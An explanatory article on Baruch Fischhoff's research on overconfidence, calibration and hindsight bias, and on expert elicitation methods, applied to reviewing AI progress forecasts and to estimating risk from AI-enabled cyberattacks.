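# Baruch Fischhoff's research on expert judgment and overconfidence, and its use in assessing AI forecasts

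## How Fischhoff measured overconfidence

Baruch Fischhoff is an American psychologist who studies how people, including experts, judge what they know and what will happen. Much of his early research concerns overconfidence, which means giving probabilities too close to 0 or 100%, or ranges too narrow, for what one knows. He and his colleagues worked mostly with quiz questions and later with physicists' measurements. The findings matter for artificial intelligence because the debate about it relies heavily on the same kind of estimate, such as a 50% chance of human-level AI by a certain year or a 5% chance of catastrophe. Nobody can check those estimates against events yet, so the next best option is to look at how accurate such estimates have been in fields where people could check them.

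Fischhoff received his doctorate in 1975 from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where his advisors were Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists best known for cataloguing systematic errors in human judgment. His first well-known experiments, on hindsight, date from the same year. By then he had moved to Eugene, Oregon, where he worked with Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, and in 1987 he went to Carnegie Mellon University. On AI, his curriculum vitae lists a 2019 study that compared an AI warning system with physicians, and a 2019 letter to *Nature* about the "Moral Machine", an online experiment that asked the public whom a self-driving car should spare. Neither forecasts AI progress. Other people have linked his findings to AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability.

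### Scoring a set of probabilities

An event given a 70% chance can fail to happen without the forecast being wrong, so judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Resolution is how well the probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. A forecaster can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, in a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning has perfect calibration but no resolution, because the forecasts don't help people tell wet days from dry ones.

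The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper in a weather journal, covers both. Take the gap between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Square the gaps and average them. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and always saying 50% earns exactly 0.25. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

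The calculation starts by grouping forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution is the squared gap between the group's share and the overall share of events that happened, averaged the same way. Base-rate uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus that share, and in ordinary forecasting the forecaster cannot change it.

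Suppose a forecaster makes 50 forecasts at 90% and 50 at 10%. Of the first group, 35 come true (70%), and of the second, 15 do (30%). Each group's rate differs from its stated probability by 0.2, so the calibration error is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. Half of all the events happened, and each group's rate differs from that overall rate by 0.2, so resolution is also 0.04. Base-rate uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score is 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.25, the same as a person who knew nothing would get by saying 50% every time.

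This forecaster does know something, since the events they rated 90% likely happened more than twice as often as those they rated 10% likely. But overconfidence cancelled all the value of that knowledge. If the forecaster had said 70% and 30% instead, the score would have been 0.21.

### Wrong when certain

In the basic experiment, a volunteer reads a question with two possible answers, picks one, and states the probability that the pick is correct, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. The researchers then take all the answers given the same probability, such as 90%, and count how many were right. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) summarizes the typical results of the 1970s: people were right about 60% of the time when they said 70%, and about 75% when they said 90%.

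Fischhoff was most interested in the answers people were certain of. In *Knowing with certainty* (1977), he, Slovic and Lichtenstein tried several question and response formats and found that about 20% of the answers people marked as absolutely certain were wrong. That error rate justifies odds of 4 to 1, whereas being certain means accepting any odds. The volunteers were willing to risk money on these answers, which suggests they weren't just using "100%" loosely to mean "pretty sure".

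In another 1977 paper, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked whether people who know more also judge their own knowledge better. They found that the answer depends on how hard the questions are. People are most overconfident on the hardest questions, less so on easier ones, and underconfident on quite easy ones. So a specialist may look better calibrated than a layperson on the same quiz merely because the quiz is easier for the specialist. That advantage may well disappear on questions at the edge of the specialist's field, which presumably include forecasts of a technology that does not exist yet.

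The results above come from questions with two possible answers. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips's review of the early studies, *Calibration of Probabilities*, treats ranges for unknown quantities as a separate class of task, on which people do worse. If someone gives 98% ranges for quantities such as the length of a river, the true value should fall outside them 2% of the time. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that this typically happens 20 to 45% of the time, for both experts and lay people. Ranges meant to contain the true value half the time miss it 55 to 75% of the time.

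### Physicists' error ranges

Physicists, unlike students taking a quiz, have a professional reason to know the limits of their knowledge. They publish an error range with each measurement, and colleagues later repeat the measurement with better instruments. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002; first published in 1986) used that record to test how accurate the error ranges were. For example, Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron in his 1912 oil-drop experiment. Fifteen years later, his result turned out to be off by 0.6% because of a faulty value for the viscosity of air. That error was three standard deviations (the usual measure of the likely error). A worse case comes from particle physics. Six measurements of one quantity from before 1973 agreed reasonably well with each other, but the more accurate ones made since then differ from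 the average of those six by about seven standard deviations.

Henrion and Fischhoff defined a "surprise index" as the share of new results that differ from the old result by more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations. If the old error ranges were right and errors followed a normal curve, the index would be 2%. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that it was between about 10 and 40%. Assuming a normal curve, the stated standard deviations were too small by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.7.

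The newer measurement has its own error, which can produce some "surprises" even when the older range reflected the true uncertainty. Thirty years later, the physicist David Bailey accounted for this error, using far more data. In *Not Normal* (2016), he took 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, paired up the measurements of each quantity, and divided every disagreement by the two stated errors combined.

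| Kind of measurement | Pairs more than 2 combined errors apart | Pairs more than 5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Expected under a normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

The bottom row covers comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same sample without knowing the expected value or each other's results. These laboratories disagree the most. This may be partly because some of them were commercial, but even national laboratories comparing their most important standards were more than five errors apart in 6.2% of pairs. Bailey notes that earlier results may influence later ones in physics. If so, some of the better agreement in the other rows comes from physicists knowing roughly what result to expect.

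An error range should leave room for surprises that nobody can name, because their frequency across a whole field can be looked up. At the LEP particle collider near Geneva, leakage currents from a local electric railway ran through the machine's vacuum pipe and disturbed its magnetic field, and for the first five years nobody had thought of trains. It seems harsh to blame a physicist for leaving out that particular cause, but a range with no room for surprises can still fairly be called overconfident. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe how to widen the range by treating the stated standard deviation as itself uncertain and probably too small. If the amount of uncertainty is chosen to fit physical measurements, the chance that the true value lies more than two stated standard deviations from the estimate rises from 5% to about 25%. If it is chosen to fit old projections of population and energy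 use, the chance is almost 50%.

### Contrary reasons and practice

People may be overconfident because they overlook evidence against their answers, so Koriat and colleagues tested whether making them consider it would help. They used paid volunteers recruited through a student newspaper advertisement, 68 of whom provided usable data. Each volunteer answered ten questions in the normal way. For ten more, they first had to write down every reason they could find for and against each of the two possible answers, and rate how strong each reason was. In the normal condition, their average stated probability was 72.0% and they got 62.9% right, an excess of 9.1 points. When they wrote out reasons, the excess fell to 2.8 points. Calibration error fell from 0.022 to 0.005, among the best results the researchers had ever seen, and the Brier score fell from 0.246 to 0.209. Resolution also rose, but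 the increase could be due to chance.

A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which kinds of reasons improve calibration. After choosing an answer, one group wrote a reason that supported it, one group wrote a reason against it, and one group wrote both. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference (overconfidence was 9.8 points without it and 9.4 with it), presumably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. Writing a contrary reason reduced calibration error from 0.015 to 0.009. The researchers concluded that only contrary reasons help.

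The "only" is less well supported than it seems. In the group that wrote both reasons, calibration error fell from 0.012 to 0.006, the same drop, though here it was not statistically significant. The fall in overconfidence itself was not significant in any of the three groups. The second experiment supports the more modest conclusion that writing one more argument in your own favour does not help, while writing one against may help a little. The big improvement came from the more laborious version, in which people wrote all the reasons on all sides.

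People also found the contrary reason hard to produce. The researchers dropped 11 of the 66 people in that group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons. In the first experiment, people's confidence correlated with the strength of the first reason they listed for their chosen answer (0.66) but had almost no correlation with the strength of the first reason they listed against it (−0.02).

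The other remedy is practice. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, put people through 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments each, with detailed feedback after every session. The training improved calibration, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. On questions of similar difficulty to those in the reasons experiment, the 12 trainees' overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0. A shorter course of three sessions produced the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks, but not at all to two others.

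The trainees learned quickly, but their improvement carried over to only some other tasks, which suggests that they learned to lower their numbers rather than to judge better what they knew. In *Categorical Confidence* (1983), Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein wrote that few remedies had proved effective and that those that worked seemed "directive in character", meaning that they may simply have hinted to people how to change their answers. Lowering the numbers is enough for some purposes, as in the worked example above, where the forecaster needed to move from 90% to 70%. But people need a track record on similar questions to know how much to lower their numbers.

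Weather forecasters, bookmakers and expert bridge players, who all get regular feedback on their judgments, show little or no overconfidence, according to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Weather forecasters also have the advantage of forecasting many similar events, as Hammitt and Shlyakhter point out. Feedback is probably not the only factor, though. Physicians estimate their patients' chances of survival reasonably well, even though they don't routinely put numbers on them. Financial analysts see company results all the time but still overestimate earnings growth.

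### Is overconfidence an artefact?

From the 1990s, a group of psychologists made two quite different arguments that much of the effect came from the experiments rather than from the people in them.

Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the choice of questions can make people look overconfident. For example, when asked whether Rome or New York lies further north, most people go by climate and wrongly say New York. But going by climate is a sensible rule that works for most pairs of cities. Someone who says "80%" because the rule works 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated for cities in general, and will look badly overconfident on a quiz whose author chose questions with surprising answers. Gigerenzer worked out conditions under which overconfidence should appear, disappear or even turn into underconfidence.

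Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu pointed to random error as a possible source of apparent overconfidence. A person might correctly sense a 75% chance of being right on each of a series of questions, but report numbers that vary randomly, sometimes 65% and sometimes 85%. Three quarters of the answers are right whichever number the person reports, so the answers marked 85% look overconfident and those marked 65% look underconfident. A researcher who studies only the answers people were surest of will therefore find overconfidence even when their underlying sense of the odds is accurate.

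Random variation in stated confidence cannot explain all of the overconfidence in the Oregon research. It should roughly average out over a whole quiz, yet volunteers in the reasons experiment still had an average confidence of 72.0% and answered only 62.9% of the questions correctly. The choice of questions also cannot explain why writing down reasons helped, since Koriat and colleagues matched their question sets for difficulty and rotated them between conditions. The way people weigh evidence must therefore play some part. Lichtenstein later returned to the theory with the statistician Joseph Kadane. Their paper, *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982), guessed that the earlier findings of overconfidence would stand, but doubted that training people to be calibrated was worth the effort.

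Still, Gigerenzer has a point about the size of the effect. The reasons experiment included some questions that only 32% of people had answered correctly, when random guessing would get 50%. Such questions are misleading, whether or not anyone meant them to be. The famous figures (75% right when people say 90%, 80% right when they say 100%) therefore apply to quizzes of that kind and shouldn't be treated as constants that hold in other fields.

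The finding that people's ranges are too narrow holds up much better against both arguments. Millikan's quantity, the charge of the electron, wasn't chosen to trick him, and Bailey selected quantities by a mechanical rule that required at least five independent measurements with clearly stated errors. Random error alone explains too little of the effect. Suppose half of a group give ranges half as wide as they should be and the other half give ranges 1.5 times as wide as they should be, so the average width is right. With normally distributed errors, their 98% ranges would miss about 12% of the time and their 50% ranges about 52%. The observed figures are 20 to 45% and 55 to 75%, which require ranges that are too narrow on average. More recent experiments by Albert Mannes and Don Moore also found this excess of precision, which the Association for Psychological Science, announcing their results,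 called a common and robust form of overconfidence.

### Ranges for AI progress

Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, applied the range test to AI by asking readers of his website for 90% ranges on future AI progress. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) explains that he did this because many people he talks to hold very confident opinions about where AI is going, and would have been "equally confident" five years earlier. He adds that it is hard to remember what one thought impossible only a few years ago. Written ranges avoid this problem because they record what people expected at the time.

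A 90% range should miss the true value one time in ten, so a well-calibrated person who answers twenty questions should miss about two. If the questions were independent, that person would miss six or more only about 1% of the time.

Questions about AI progress in the same year are not independent. A fast year can push scores on a dozen benchmarks above everyone's ranges, and a slow year can leave them below. Kadane and Lichtenstein show that, without feedback along the way, people should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard those events as independent. Six misses in one direction in one year may therefore amount to a single mistake about the pace of the field. Asking a thousand readers instead of one does not help much, because they all face the same year. Distinguishing ranges that are too narrow from bad luck requires several years of forecasts, or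 questions that do not all depend on the same trend.

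## Hindsight bias and learning from past forecasts

Written ranges like Carlini's are useful partly because people misremember what they expected, mostly in one direction, as Fischhoff showed in the 1970s. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to believe it was more likely, or easier to foresee, than it seemed beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it was the subject of Fischhoff's doctoral dissertation. *Hindsight bias*, his introduction to his papers on the subject in a later collection, describes the strong influence of Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter showed how people blamed the naval commander for missing signals that had been very hard to pick out from the noise before the attack.

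### The 1975 experiments

Fischhoff reported three experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). In Experiment 1, Israeli students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely in mountains that suited their raids, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the war ended. Each was given a different ending, only one of which was true. All the students then gave a probability for each possible ending.

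| Ending | Average probability when students read no ending | Average probability when students read this ending | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% | 2.6 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 2.3 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 1.9 |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 2.6 |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds of a British victory rose from 0.51 (33.8/66.2) to 1.34 (57.2/42.8), a 2.6-fold increase.

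Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. That gave 24 comparisons like those in the table. The reported outcome's probability rose in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and its odds rose by an average factor of 1.96. Fischhoff's statement that a report roughly doubles an outcome's "perceived likelihood" is true of the odds, not the probability. Doubling the odds raises a 10% probability to 18% and a 50% probability to 67%.

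The reported ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read of a British victory rated this fact 5.8 on average, and those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1.

In Experiment 2, Fischhoff gave 80 other students the passages with endings and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than uninformed students had, which was not significantly less than the original 10.8-point difference. In Experiment 3, he asked 94 students to guess what students who did not know the ending had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for the reported outcome than those who had not.

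### What people remembered of their own forecasts

Students in these experiments had to imagine what they or others would have said. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974, published in a journal in 1975), Ruth Beyth and Fischhoff tested how well people remember what they actually said. Before Richard Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, Israeli students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once, or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space program. Afterwards, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to repeat their original probabilities as well as they could, and then to say which events they believed had happened.

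When students recalled their forecasts two weeks later, 67% mostly remembered assigning higher probabilities than they really had to events that happened. When the gap was three to six months, the figure was 84%. The bias was much weaker for events that students believed had not happened. Only 57% mostly remembered assigning lower probabilities to those events than they really had, which could be due to chance.

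By the students' own account, 10% of the events they had originally given no chance happened, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But in the forecasts they remembered making, very few events rated below 30% had happened. Other students, who had made no forecasts and only reconstructed what they would have said, showed much the same bias, so having made a forecast did not seem to protect people from it.

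### Bias or learning?

A person who hears that the British won has learned something about such wars and may be right to raise their estimate of the chance of a British win. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrate this with an urn that holds an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour. The chance of blue on the fifth draw is then 50%. The fifth ball is blue, so the urn probably holds more blue balls than it seemed to. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the chance of blue on the next draw is now 57%. But the chance a sensible person would have given before the fifth draw is still 50%.

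Experiment 1 alone therefore cannot prove that anybody made a mistake, as Fischhoff acknowledged. Experiments 2 and 3 and the Nixon study are better evidence, because in them he asked what people would say, or had said, without knowing the outcome. Learning the outcome could not justify a higher answer to that question.

Fischhoff proposed that people absorb an outcome into what they already know as soon as they hear it. They try to fit everything together, so they give more weight to facts that match the outcome and find other outcomes hard to imagine. He also considered that people might reason backwards from the outcome, which hides the wrong turns, as solving a maze from the exit does. Or they might start from a probability of 100% and adjust downwards too little. He preferred the first explanation because making sense of the past takes so little effort that people may not notice they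 have done it, which would explain why they cannot undo it on request.

Fischhoff thought the main harm of hindsight bias was to learning. Whenever people look back at events, they also test the theories they use to predict future ones. If they remember the past as less surprising than it was, those tests are too easy, and theories survive when they should not. People then underestimate how much they have to learn, which Fischhoff calls a form of overconfidence in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025).

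### Replications

The average hindsight bias across the literature is modest. *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, 2012) cites a meta-analysis of 95 studies with an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. In an earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (1991), Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found a correlation of 0.17, which is about the same size and which they called small. They also found that quiz questions can produce unusually large effects.

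Two direct replications of Experiment 2 disagree. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found the bias, with an average effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. (The interval printed with it, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided, so one of these numbers may be a misprint.)

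FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page on the 1975 paper in an online atlas of replications, lists Chen's study as a success and Seda's as a failure. It also lists a second failure, by Pinto in 2024, but the quoted result matches Seda's almost word for word and both studies looked at depressive symptoms, so the two entries may well describe the same data. Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on how people judge research findings, and found an effect of 0.40 among 608 people, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

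Chance probably does not explain the disagreement. If Seda and colleagues split their sample evenly among five groups, as in the original design, each group had about 86 people. Comparing two groups of that size would detect an effect of 0.60 about 97% of the time, but an effect of 0.39 only about 72% of the time. The Brazilian result is therefore easier to reconcile with the older literature than with Chen's result.

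The choice of story may matter more. In Fischhoff's Experiment 2, the average shift was about 14 points for one of the psychotherapy cases but about 1 point for the Gurkha war. He could see no reason for the weak result other than sampling error.

Hindsight bias may also depend on how people interpret the task. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, argue that an experimenter who prints the outcome beside the question seems to be inviting people to use it, even while telling them not to. They gave 90 people short scenarios. On average, participants gave the actual outcome a probability of 50% when the scenario omitted it and 59% when the scenario included it. When the researchers showed them the second kind of scenario again with the outcome removed, the average fell back to 49%, though nobody could have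 forgotten the outcome in that time. The researchers had explained hindsight bias at the start, so some participants may simply have lowered their numbers because they knew which way the error goes. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that people can't set aside an outcome once they have absorbed it.

Hindsight bias seems to be real, but its size varies a lot with the task, so taking 10 points off a remembered AI forecast is not justified as a standard correction.

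### Reviewing AI forecasts fairly

Many AI safety readers know of the bias from a 2007 LessWrong forum post, also titled *Hindsight bias*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky mistakenly credits the Gurkha experiment, which was Fischhoff's alone, to Fischhoff and Beyth. A commenter searched Fischhoff and Beyth's paper for the Gurkha war and could not find it.

The post also describes an experiment on blame by Kamin and Rachlinski, based on a real lawsuit. It concerned whether a city had been negligent in deciding not to hire a watcher for a drawbridge. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to require precautions. Of those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. Telling a third group to avoid hindsight bias made no real difference (56%).

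Hindsight can also distort how people judge an AI advance and those who failed to predict it. Suppose an AI system passes a difficult mathematics exam years before most people expected. The trends that pointed towards it now seem important, much as the officers' caution did to students who had read of a British victory, and the trends that pointed elsewhere are easy to forget. A researcher who gave the result a 30% chance may remember having said 50%, and conclude that it was fairly obvious and they should have been ready. Fischhoff and Beyth use the same two numbers to show why this is harmful. The researcher may decide to prepare next time for anything they rate at 50%, and then be unprepared again when something they rated at 30% happens.

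People who gave the exam result a 10% chance were not necessarily foolish or badly calibrated, though a forecast of 0.1% would be stronger evidence of poor judgment. Successful forecasts need the same scrutiny, because someone who predicted ten imminent advances and was right about one will look far-sighted if people remember only that one.

Ignored warnings raise a similar problem. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal stiffened in the cold, and the seals had shown signs of trouble before. Yudkowsky argues that preventing the disaster would have meant acting on every warning that looked equally serious at the time, which would have cost far more than fixing the seals. One commenter replied that organisations do make avoidable mistakes, and that critics are not wrong merely because a bias could explain their criticism. The objection is fair, and records from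 the time are needed to tell avoidable mistakes from those that only look avoidable in hindsight.

The most basic record of an AI forecast is a dated probability for a clearly defined event. The date shows what the forecaster could have known. A reviewer also needs the same person's other forecasts from that period, including those for advances that never happened.

The record should include the forecaster's reasons. Wu and colleagues cite a small 1987 study in which people showed less hindsight bias when they could see a written record of their earlier thoughts. Similarly, in their own experiment, people who had seen a clear photograph overestimated how many others would spot a person in a blurred version, but overestimated less when they could see where those others had looked. Knowing the reasons also helps people learn from a forecast. If someone wrongly expected slow progress because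 they thought training data would run out, the lesson depends on whether the data lasted or progress continued without it.

Forecasters should also write down the other outcomes they think possible, because thinking of them afterwards doesn't reliably reduce hindsight bias. Wu and colleagues count five studies, with a total of 18 questions, in which researchers had people consider alternatives after the fact. The bias fell significantly on ten questions and rose on two. It may have risen because struggling to imagine an alternative makes the real outcome seem inevitable.

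A written forecast helps only if someone goes back to it. The students in the Nixon study had also written down their forecasts, but they did not have them at hand. Scientists often preregister their studies, recording their predictions and methods before seeing the results, partly to guard against hindsight bias. Hartmut Blank and colleagues surveyed 351 people presenting conference posters and found almost no correlation (−0.01) between preregistration and how expected the results seemed afterwards, as Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*. Blank's team suspects that researchers have overestimated how general the bias is. The survey relied on what presenters said after they knew their results, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if they reread their predictions first.

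Reviewers can also judge the written reasons before they look at the outcome, though they will already know a famous AI result. They should keep the old forecast separate from the next one. The researcher who gave the exam result a 30% chance should probably give a higher probability for the next exam, as with the urn, but the first forecast still counts as 30%.

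## Formal expert elicitation of technologies and risks

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' probabilities or ranges for a defined quantity, together with their reasons. Planning this in advance makes a forecast easier to review later. Researchers use elicitation mostly where data are scarce, for example to estimate the cost of a new kind of power plant decades from now. In 1990, Granger Morgan and Max Henrion (Fischhoff's co-author on the physical constants study) wrote that elicited judgments "may be seriously flawed, but are often the only game in town". The American think tank IFP opens its 2023 article *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* with this quotation.

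### How an elicitation runs

The organisers begin by defining a quantity that somebody could in principle check. Fischhoff (2012), in *Communicating Uncertainty*, points out that even rain forecasts can be ambiguous. People have a feeling for what 70% means, but many don't know whether it refers to how much of the day will be wet, how much of the area will be wet, or the chance of measurable rain at the weather station (in the United States, it is the last). Asking whether AI will "transform the economy" by 2035 is much more ambiguous, because two experts could expect exactly the same events and still give different answers.

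Next, the organisers choose experts who cover the relevant kinds of knowledge, including people who disagree. The experts review the main evidence and learn about common errors such as overconfidence.

The interviewer then asks for the extremes before the best guess, because an expert who starts with a best guess tends to stay close to it and give too narrow a range. Fischhoff recommends collecting a minimum, a maximum and some values in between, such as one that the truth has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

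The interviewer then probes for reasons, typically with a prompt such as "Suppose the true cost turned out to be above your maximum. How could that have happened?" An expert who can think of a plausible explanation should widen the range. This approach applies the finding that people rarely think of contrary reasons unless asked.

Finally, the organisers decide whether to combine the answers. Suppose one expert's best guess for a cost is $15, with a range of $10 to $20, and another's is $50, with a range of $40 to $60. Averaging the best guesses gives $32.50, which both experts consider very unlikely. Giving each expert's range half the weight keeps both ranges in the combined answer. An article in Resources, a magazine on environmental policy, recommends combining experts' uncertainties in this way, with more weight for experts who have judged their own uncertainty well in the past. Reporting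 the answers separately may be more useful when experts disagree because they hold different theories.

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), three rounds typically take three to four months. A risk assessment of five American nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and took years.

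Even a careful elicitation procedure does not eliminate overconfidence. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, which pools 16 elicitations of 169 experts on future energy costs, describes it as a persistent problem.

### How the question shapes the answer

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked how often each branch would be the cause. People who saw versions with whole branches missing should have given "all other problems" a much larger share to cover the missing causes, but they raised it far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. A branch also seemed more important when the researchers split it into two.

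When researchers ask an open question about a probability, they sometimes get far more answers of "50%" than any smooth spread of opinion would produce. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002), which Fischhoff co-wrote, attributes the excess to people who say "fifty-fifty" when they mean "I don't know". Showing people a scale from 0 to 100% reduces the problem, and the paper offers ways to redistribute the excess 50s in existing data.

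People who say "fifty-fifty" because they have no idea can badly distort a group's average. If half of a group thinks an event has a 4% chance and the other half answers this way, the average is 27%, which no one in the group believes.

### The bird flu survey of 2005

In October 2005, when many people feared an H5N1 bird flu pandemic, the epidemiologist Larry Brilliant was preparing a meeting of public health and technology experts. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 19 medical experts and 17 experts from related fields who attended. Their main question was how likely H5N1 was to become an "efficient human-to-human transmitter" within three years. They defined this as able to spread through at least two generations of human infections, so laboratories and health agencies could eventually settle the question.

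The medical experts' median answer was about 15%. The other experts gave much higher probabilities. They were also much more hopeful about vaccines and antiviral drugs, which the medical experts thought had almost no chance of being adequate. The two groups made similarly dire predictions of how many people would suffer if the virus started to spread.

Fischhoff suspects that the technology experts had noticed how worried the medical experts were and assumed that the probability was high. But even a 10% chance of efficient spread justified a lot of worry, because the experts expected the virus to kill about 15% of the people it infected. He adds that the vast press coverage of H5N1 didn't include the probability, so the public had to guess it from the tone.

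No H5N1 pandemic followed. A single result can't show which group was better calibrated, but this one somewhat favours the medical experts. The absence of a pandemic had a 90% chance if a 10% forecast was right, three times the 30% chance it had if a 70% forecast was right.

### Forecasting new technologies

In 2021, Fischhoff, with Savage, Davis and Morgan, wrote about forecasts of the cost and performance of technologies. Reviews of past forecasts had found that experts were often inaccurate and seriously overconfident. The four researchers argued that forecasters need help thinking about factors outside the technology, such as policy, economics and public acceptance. An engineer who thinks only about the engineering is like someone looking at a fault tree with branches missing.

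They proposed going back and forth between technical specialists and people who know about public policy and how technologies spread, then combining the two groups' judgments. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on these broader factors gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help. This is encouraging because ranges are usually too narrow, but only the eventual outcomes can show whether the new ranges are wide enough or too wide.

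Relying less on experts' forecasts may be better for some technologies. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' forecasts of energy costs with those from statistical models. They checked forecasts made from various past years against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges captured the true costs more often than the experts' did, and their middle estimates were closer. For 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. However, all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, so replacing experts with a model would not have removed the main error.

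Experts can also seem too hopeful. Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, report that the International Energy Agency used expert elicitation to project that geothermal power costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. Their own data on 206 plants show that costs have risen by about 20% with each doubling of total capacity. The comparison isn't a fair test of the agency's experts, because they were counting partly on new drilling methods and 2035 is still years away.

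Mueller and colleagues asked experts to judge traits of new geothermal technologies that affect how fast costs fall, rather than to forecast the costs themselves. These traits included how complex a project is and how much each site needs its own design. People who drill wells can judge from experience how much sites differ, but they have no such experience of costs in 2035. Past technologies show how such traits relate to costs. Solar panels are standardised and became cheap quickly, while nuclear plants are complex and did not. The researchers concluded that new geothermal methods are unlikely to match the rapid worldwide price falls of other renewables. The method still assumes that these traits will affect new technologies as they affected older ones.

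### Elicitation for AI-enabled cyberattacks

AI companies' safety policies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, without estimating how much harm would follow. The non-profit SaferAI has tried to estimate that harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break an attack into parts that experts can estimate separately. For cybercrime, the expected yearly damage is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attacks each launches in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does.

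To obtain the estimates, they use the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi method whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and privately gives a first estimate.
2. Discuss: the experts compare their answers and reasons with the help of a facilitator.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

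Each estimate has a most likely value and a range. A computer then repeatedly picks a random value from each range and multiplies these values together, which produces a range for the total damage.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-round elicitation with nine cybersecurity experts on a ransomware scenario. The experts were asked to suppose that attackers could use an AI able to solve a particular benchmark task, and to estimate how each part of the calculation would change. They varied a lot in how confident they were about their own uncertainty. Their answers differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities. They also differed more when the benchmark tasks were harder and the experts had to imagine a more capable AI.

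Part of the difference arises because probabilities, unlike the number of attackers, cannot exceed 100%. Still, if two experts differ by a factor of three on each of attackers, attacks and damage, all in the same direction, their totals differ by a factor of 27 even if they agree on the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now, and see more value in showing experts precisely where they disagree.

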